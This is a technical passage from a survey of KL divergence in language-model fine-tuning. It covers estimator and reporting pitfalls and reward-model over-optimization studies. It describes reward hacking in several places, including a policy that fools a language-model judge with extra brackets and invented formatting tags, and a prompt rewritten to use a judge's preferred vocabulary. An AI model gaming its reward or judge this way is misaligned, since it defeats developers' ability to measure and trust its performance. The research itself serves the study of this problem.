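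Putting k1 in the reward can also go wrong with some algorithms. GRPO divides the rewards in each group of answers by their standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the penalty, and the division cancels β, so a small β has the same effect as a large one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the penalty after the division. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, whose main experiments used an algorithm without that division.

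Yao and colleagues also point out that a token-by-token penalty in the loss ignores how a token affects later divergence. Suppose the trained policy matches the reference policy after one choice of first token but diverges from it by 5 nats after another. A true KL penalty would discourage the second choice, but a token-by-token penalty in the loss depends only on the first token's own probability ratio. Their method penalizes each token for its own log ratio and those of all the tokens that follow.

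### DeepSeek's correction

DeepSeek changed k3 when training DeepSeek-V3.2. GRPO draws a batch of responses and then updates the policy several times, so most updates use responses from a slightly older policy. DeepSeek multiplies k3 at each token by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the older policy. This corrects the value of k3 for the use of older responses. It also corrects the gradient at that token, because differentiating the ratio adds the missing effect of the current parameters on how often the token occurs. In the example above, the correction changes the gradient from 0.40 to 0.55, even if the current and older policies are identical.

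DeepSeek was mainly concerned about tokens that had become much rarer than under the reference policy. Suppose a token has a probability of 10% under the reference policy and 0.01% under the current policy. When that token appears in a sample, ordinary k3 in the loss pushes its probability up with a weight of 999. With the correction, the weight is about 6.9 (ln 1,000) multiplied by the ratio of the token's current probability to its older one. DeepSeek says the large weights made updates noisy and training unstable. The correction works one token at a time, so the text before each token still comes from the older policy, and the correction doesn't account for the effect on later tokens.

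### From the logged number to the divergence

Even with a correct estimator, the reported KL value can be one that can't be used in any bound. The most common reason is averaging per token, which discards the length of the responses. Multiplying by the average length doesn't always recover the total. For example, GRPO, as DeepSeek defines it, averages within each response first and then across responses. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total log ratio of 10 nats, and another has 10,000 tokens and a total of 100 nats. The mean is 55 nats per response. GRPO's averaging gives 0.055 nats per token, and multiplying this by the mean length of 5,050 tokens gives about 278 nats.

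Clipping makes the reported KL too low when the large log ratios are positive. In the earlier example, a policy put all of its 50 nats into one token that begins a command to delete files. If the software clips log ratios at 5, it reports 5 nats.

Samples from an older policy also distort the estimate. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is unbiased only if the tokens came from the policy being scored. On other tokens, its average is still nonnegative but estimates neither KL divergence. If the older policy in the two-outcome example agreed 40% of the time and the current one agrees 50% of the time, k1 averages 0.29 and k3 averages 0.45, while the true value is 0.51. NVIDIA made four updates per batch of responses in its long training run, so the later updates used samples from an older policy. Reweighting whole responses would remove the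 bias, but the weights vary enormously. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely than before, the response's weight is about 21,000.

The policy that generated the samples may differ from the current one even without an update. DeepSeek notes that the fast software used to generate responses can differ in its details from the software used for training. DeepSeek's models send each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, and the two programs sometimes chose different subnetworks for the same text. DeepSeek reused the choices from generation during training and found this crucial for stability.

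Many systems also truncate sampling. Top-p sampling, for example, picks only from the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%. This raises the probability of each remaining token by a factor of up to 1/0.9, which can add 0.105 nats per token, or 105 nats over 1,000 tokens. An estimate from the full probabilities therefore describes a different policy from the one people use. Changing the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more or less varied, also changes the policy. NVIDIA sampled at a temperature of 1.2 during training, and a KL value from those samples wouldn't apply at another temperature.

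No estimator based on samples can fully account for outputs that never appear in them. Suppose a policy produces the high-scoring gibberish that Kwa and colleagues found in 0.1% of its responses. This adds 1.3 nats to the divergence, but a sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no gibberish, in which case k1 omits this divergence. The exact sum at each token does better if the rare behavior starts with a rare choice after a common opening. If the policy takes the 50-nat token 0.1% of the time, the exact sum includes that token's contribution of about 0.04 nats whenever the opening appears, even if the policy didn't pick the token. It can't include divergence that occurs only in later text that wasn't sampled.

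### Resetting the reference

Even an exact KL value can understate how far a policy has moved from the original reference if developers replaced the reference during training. Suppose they train a policy to give only the 0.67% of the reference policy's responses that score highest on the proxy. By the formula for conditioning, its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/0.0067), or about 5 nats. They then make this policy the new reference and repeat. Each stage keeps a fraction e^(−5) of what the previous one kept, so after ten stages the policy gives only the top e^(−50) of the original responses, about 2 in 10²². It is then 50 nats from the original reference, although the KL value reported at each stage is 5 nats.

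With σ = 1, the limit on added proxy error is 3.2 at 5 nats and 10 at 50 nats. A KL of 5 nats can make a bad behavior certain only if it occurs in at least 1 in 148 reference responses, whereas 50 nats is enough to guarantee almost anything a fluent writer might do.

Adding up the divergences from each stage doesn't give an upper bound on the total either, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. If the proxy reward is normally distributed and each stage raises its mean as far as 5 nats allow, the mean moves by 3.2 standard deviations per stage. After ten stages it has moved by 32, and the divergence from the original model is 500 nats, although the stages sum to only 50. If later stages undo earlier ones, the divergence could instead be close to zero. Developers therefore have to measure the divergence from the original model directly.

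NVIDIA reset the reference several times over eight consecutive training runs, after validation performance fell or stopped improving, and sometimes after a sudden jump in the KL divergence. One reset restored the model's coding performance after a sharp decline. Resetting is a sensible repair when training on checkable problems. But it returns the KL value to zero, sometimes right after a jump that was a warning sign, so the value no longer measures how far the model has moved from the original reference.

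Training can make a policy's coverage much worse while its average reward rises, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that resets can solve this problem. They measure coverage by the average number of responses one would have to sample to see a best one.

Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.1, and another has reward 0.8 and probability 0.5. Many rare responses with reward 0 share the remaining probability, so the average reward is 0.5. A basic policy-gradient update raises each response's log-odds score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. This product is 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 for the best response and 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15 for the second-best. The update therefore makes the second-best response more likely and the best one less likely, so the best response's score rises by even less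 at the next update.

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the original model needs at most six samples on average to find a best response, yet training to within ε of the highest reward takes a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√ε. This holds even with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength toward the original model. The policy can come within ε of the highest reward only if the penalty is weak, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the best response has become extremely rare.

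With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty, keeping the policy in a region where learning is easy. If each stage comes close enough to its own optimum, the shortfall in reward after T stages is at most β · log(2C)/T, where C is the original model's coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, 25 stages bring the shortfall to at most 0.1. For most prompts, every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the original model. For policies that are linear in fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that the total number of steps grows only polynomially.

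They aim for efficient learning and take the reward as correct. Their formula for exact stages gives the policy after t stages as the original model tilted by exp(t · r/β), the same policy that a single run with a fixed reference and penalty β/t would give. In the Great Wall example, ten stages at β = 2 end at the policy for β = 0.2, as a hundred small updates did earlier, even though no stage moves the policy more than 0.05 nats from its latest reference. Resets thus help the policy reach the proxy's optimum, which a KL budget is meant to prevent when the proxy is flawed.

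### What a usable KL value needs

Before anyone can put a reported KL value into a bound such as σ · √(2·KL), the report has to state:

- which model is the reference, and whether it stayed the same throughout training. The σ in the bound must describe proxy errors on that model's responses.
- the direction of the divergence, and its total per response or per episode. If the report gives a per-token figure, it must also say how the developers averaged it and how long the responses were.
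- which prompts the developers used, and how unevenly the divergence is spread over them, because an average can hide prompts on which the policy has moved much further.
- the temperature, truncation and software that produced the samples. These should match the system people will use, and the samples should come from the final policy.
- the estimator, any clipping, the number of samples and an upper confidence limit.

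The confidence limit is the hardest of these to supply. Suppose developers sample 10,000 responses, compute the exact divergence at each token, and find that the total per response averages 10 nats. If they know that no response's total can exceed 50 nats, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true divergence is at most 10.6 nats. Without such a maximum, a few responses too rare to appear in the sample could raise the true divergence by any amount. Developers who want a provable limit would therefore have to cap the divergence while the model generates text, as Cohen and colleagues did with the policy network in their silent-teacher experiment.

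## Does KL divergence predict over-optimization in experiments?

KL divergence predicts fairly well when the true reward will stop rising if the training method and reward model are fixed, but it predicts poorly across different methods or reward models. In one experiment, a policy 114 nats from its reference was about as good as another 9 nats away.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimization directly would take a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used 90% of the labels to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter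 language model against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

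Write d for √KL. The gain in gold score was close to

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and

d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

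Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and they acknowledge that it can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. For best-of-n, both a and b changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. In the best-of-n formula, halving b with a fixed doubles the peak's height and moves it to four times the KL divergence. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

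Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. When the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, optimizing the proxy raises both, as in an earlier example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

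### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at equal KL

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it, though they give no single ratio. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, while the KL of their PPO runs without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, which increases KL without increasing exploitation, and a small, well-chosen change can alter behavior a great deal. At equal proxy scores, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold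 scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but its gold score at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping early would. This fits the theory, because the optimal penalized policy has the highest proxy reward for its KL, but not necessarily the highest true reward. The researchers warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits each update's distance from the previous policy, so the runs without a penalty were still somewhat constrained.

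Collecting new labels during training could postpone the decline. If developers retrain the proxy over k rounds, the fitted formula implies an extra gain of b · d · log k in the gold score. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it over-optimizes too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

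Win rates first rose with KL and then fell for all three methods. With weak penalties, most policies performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse as their KL continued to rise. IPO was less prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. At the same β, the smallest models moved much further from the reference and began to over-optimize almost immediately.

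Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the same shape as their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. So the experiments support the claim that win rates rise and then fall with √KL, but they don't show which formula is right.

DPO's β also controls KL less directly than a KL penalty does in reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two comparisons, where the first response is preferred to the second in one comparison and the second to the first in the other. DPO's loss is lowest whenever training changes the probabilities of those two responses by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy gives the third response one time in 1,000 and splits the rest equally between the other two. A policy that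 never gives the third response then has the same loss, at every β, as a policy that always gives it. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.001 nats for the policy that never gives it and 6.9 nats for the policy that always does.

### How many nats can the data support?

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that includes both the KL budget K and the number of comparisons M. If responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, then

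gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. The first term is the usual KL limit. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data give no information about any others. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, only about 600 of the compared responses are relevant, and log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4 nats. A larger KL budget would not raise the limit. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise this figure by only 4.6 nats.

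The paper recommends increasing the budget in line with log(pM) and warns that a faster increase risks over-optimization. But its model explains only a plateau in true reward, not a decline. In the proof, the proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, so its scores are correct on average. With this proxy, a larger budget can never lower the expected true reward.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n to samples from a 4-billion-parameter model, with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

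A line in log M explained 99.0%, so this proxy can't separate the two logarithmic forms. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favored √log M. Either way, the benefit of data grows slowly, since √log M rises by only 40% as M grows from 600 to 300,000. These fits concern the height of the peak rather than the KL at which it occurs. The results come from selecting or reweighting samples from the reference, not from training policies, so they don't show how PPO would behave.

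### A good policy at 114 nats

If exploitation depends on the reward model's errors, correcting those errors should allow a larger KL divergence without harm. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this by making a reward model pessimistic. They trained it on human comparisons in the usual way. Then they repeatedly sampled 64 responses to a prompt, took the one the model scored highest, and trained the model to lower that response's score relative to the score of a response from the reference policy. They also kept training the model to fit the human comparisons, which prevented it from lowering every high score.

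They then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged whether the Pythia model's summaries were better than human-written ones. Before PPO training, they won 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model | KL penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
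| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

Removing the KL penalty made the policy much worse with the ordinary reward model but improved it with the pessimistic one. The difference between 40.8% and 40.2% is too small to show that pessimism beats a KL penalty, but the last row shows that a policy can reach a KL divergence of more than 100 nats and remain good.

The table compares the two reward models at different KLs, 192.6 and 114 nats. Best-of-n provides a fairer comparison because its KL depends on n and barely on the reward model. At n = 64, or about 3.2 nats, the win rate was 39.2% with the pessimistic model and 32.0% with the ordinary one. At n = 16, or about 1.8 nats, the rates were 38.2% and 28.4%. The amount of exploitation at a given KL therefore depends on which errors the reward model makes.

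Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it applies to best-of-n policies, not to the PPO policy at 114 nats. The guarantee compares best-of-n policies only with policies whose responses the training data cover well, and it assumes that the true reward is among the functions the reward model could learn.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) targeted one known error of reward models, the preference for long answers. They trained a reward model with two outputs, one tracking length and the other quality, and discarded the length output before reinforcement learning. At equal response length, policies trained on the remaining quality output did better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. With an ordinary reward model, a stronger KL penalty kept answers shorter but also lowered their judged quality. Once the researchers clipped extreme rewards, the strength of the penalty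 made little difference.

### Resets and gradient regularization

Changing how a policy is trained can also change its true reward at a given KL, even with the same reward model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed KL penalty with one whose reference they regularly replaced with the current policy. They trained models with GRPO to summarize Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

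| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also plotted gold score against KL from the original model. Resetting the reference did better than keeping it fixed at any penalty strength they tried. If every stage between resets were optimized exactly, the final policy would be the same as from one run with a weaker penalty. The difference must therefore come from real training not reaching those optima.

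Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long stages guide the policy toward "flat" optima, where small changes to its parameters barely lower the proxy reward. During each stage, the gradient first grew and then shrank after the reward had leveled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses.

They then encouraged flatness directly by penalizing the squared size of the gradient, with no KL penalty. They argue that similar responses should have similar true rewards, so a narrow spike in the proxy is probably an error. The next table compares this gradient penalty with other methods on Qwen2.5 models. The first two rows show win rates on general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The other rows show the percentage of grade-school math problems answered correctly.

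| Training reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule-based math checker | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule-based math checker | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model as math judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model as math judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

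The last row shows the clearest benefit of a KL penalty. The 1.5B model answered 37.5% of the problems correctly before training. Training against the judge reduced this to 1.9% without a penalty and raised it to 55.5% with one. In the 0.5B model's runs, the policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. With a rule-based checker, which was harder to fool, the KL penalty reduced the 0.5B model's accuracy by 8 points.

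The gradient penalty did best in every row, but the table compares final results rather than results at equal KL. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favor regions where the proxy is wrong but flat. A reward model could have this kind of error if it overrates agreement with the user regardless of how the policy words it. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models output discrete tokens.

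### Limits on edits and limits on behavior

Developers can also raise a proxy score without training, by rewriting a system's prompt. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt revision raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

Developers often cap the number of edits or the length of the prompt. These caps make revisions easier to review but, unlike a KL cap, don't limit how much behavior can change. Wahi illustrates the difference with an exact calculation on five possible outputs. A single adjustable number, capped at 2 in magnitude, represents the prompt. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31.

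When the proxy overrates two rare outputs, the best setting within the cap moves the policy 1.22 nats and raises the true reward to 0.60. The same cap allows a policy with a true reward of 0.04, 0.44 nats from the starting policy, if the proxy instead overrates the most common output. The smaller movement does far more harm because the second proxy's error is in behavior that was already common.

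The true reward also depends on the optimization method. With the first proxy and a KL of about 1.2 nats, the true reward is 0.60 for the prompt, 0.67 for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and 0.68 for best-of-9. KL alone therefore doesn't determine the true reward, even with exact KL values and a single proxy. However, the example involves no language model, so it shows only that this can happen, not that it usually does.

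### Is KL a gauge or a clock?

KL usually grows throughout a training run, so a curve that rises and then falls as KL increases might reflect training time instead. Two results fit this explanation. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they plotted win rates against an estimate of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which would be expected if any measure of change that grows steadily during training gave a similar curve.

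Other results suggest that KL does more than track training time. Gao and colleagues also trained a 6-billion-parameter policy, which accumulated less KL per step than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and therefore after different numbers of steps. This is only one pair of policies, but it favors KL over training time as a predictor of the peak. Best-of-n sampling also over-optimizes, even though it involves no training, so training time can't be the whole explanation.

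Longer training does not always mean more exploitation of the proxy. When Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference during training, they needed many more training steps than with a fixed reference, but usually got better policies.

KL is therefore most useful when developers calibrate it for a particular setup. They can measure true quality at several KL values, find where it peaks and stop similar runs near that point. A new reward model or training method could move the peak, so they would have to measure it again.

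### Can a simulated true reward be trusted?

A gold model reveals only the proxy errors that it doesn't share. If both models overrate confident answers, as all five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues did, a policy that exploits this preference appears to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between the labels and what people want. With real human labels, the true reward might therefore peak at a lower KL than these curves suggest.

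The gold model and the proxies in that study also had the same architecture, which may have made their errors more alike. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family from their proxies, which reduces this problem but can't remove biases the families share. The finding that larger proxies allow more optimization is probably more reliable than any particular peak, because a shared bias would affect proxies of every size.

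Language-model judges raise the same difficulty. In the general-instruction experiment of Ackermann and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's biases would have scored well.

Math problems with known answers avoid this circularity. The fall to 1.9% was a real loss of ability, and the KL penalty prevented it. But these experiments used small models on short problems, and the researchers repeated only the 0.5B runs with different random seeds.
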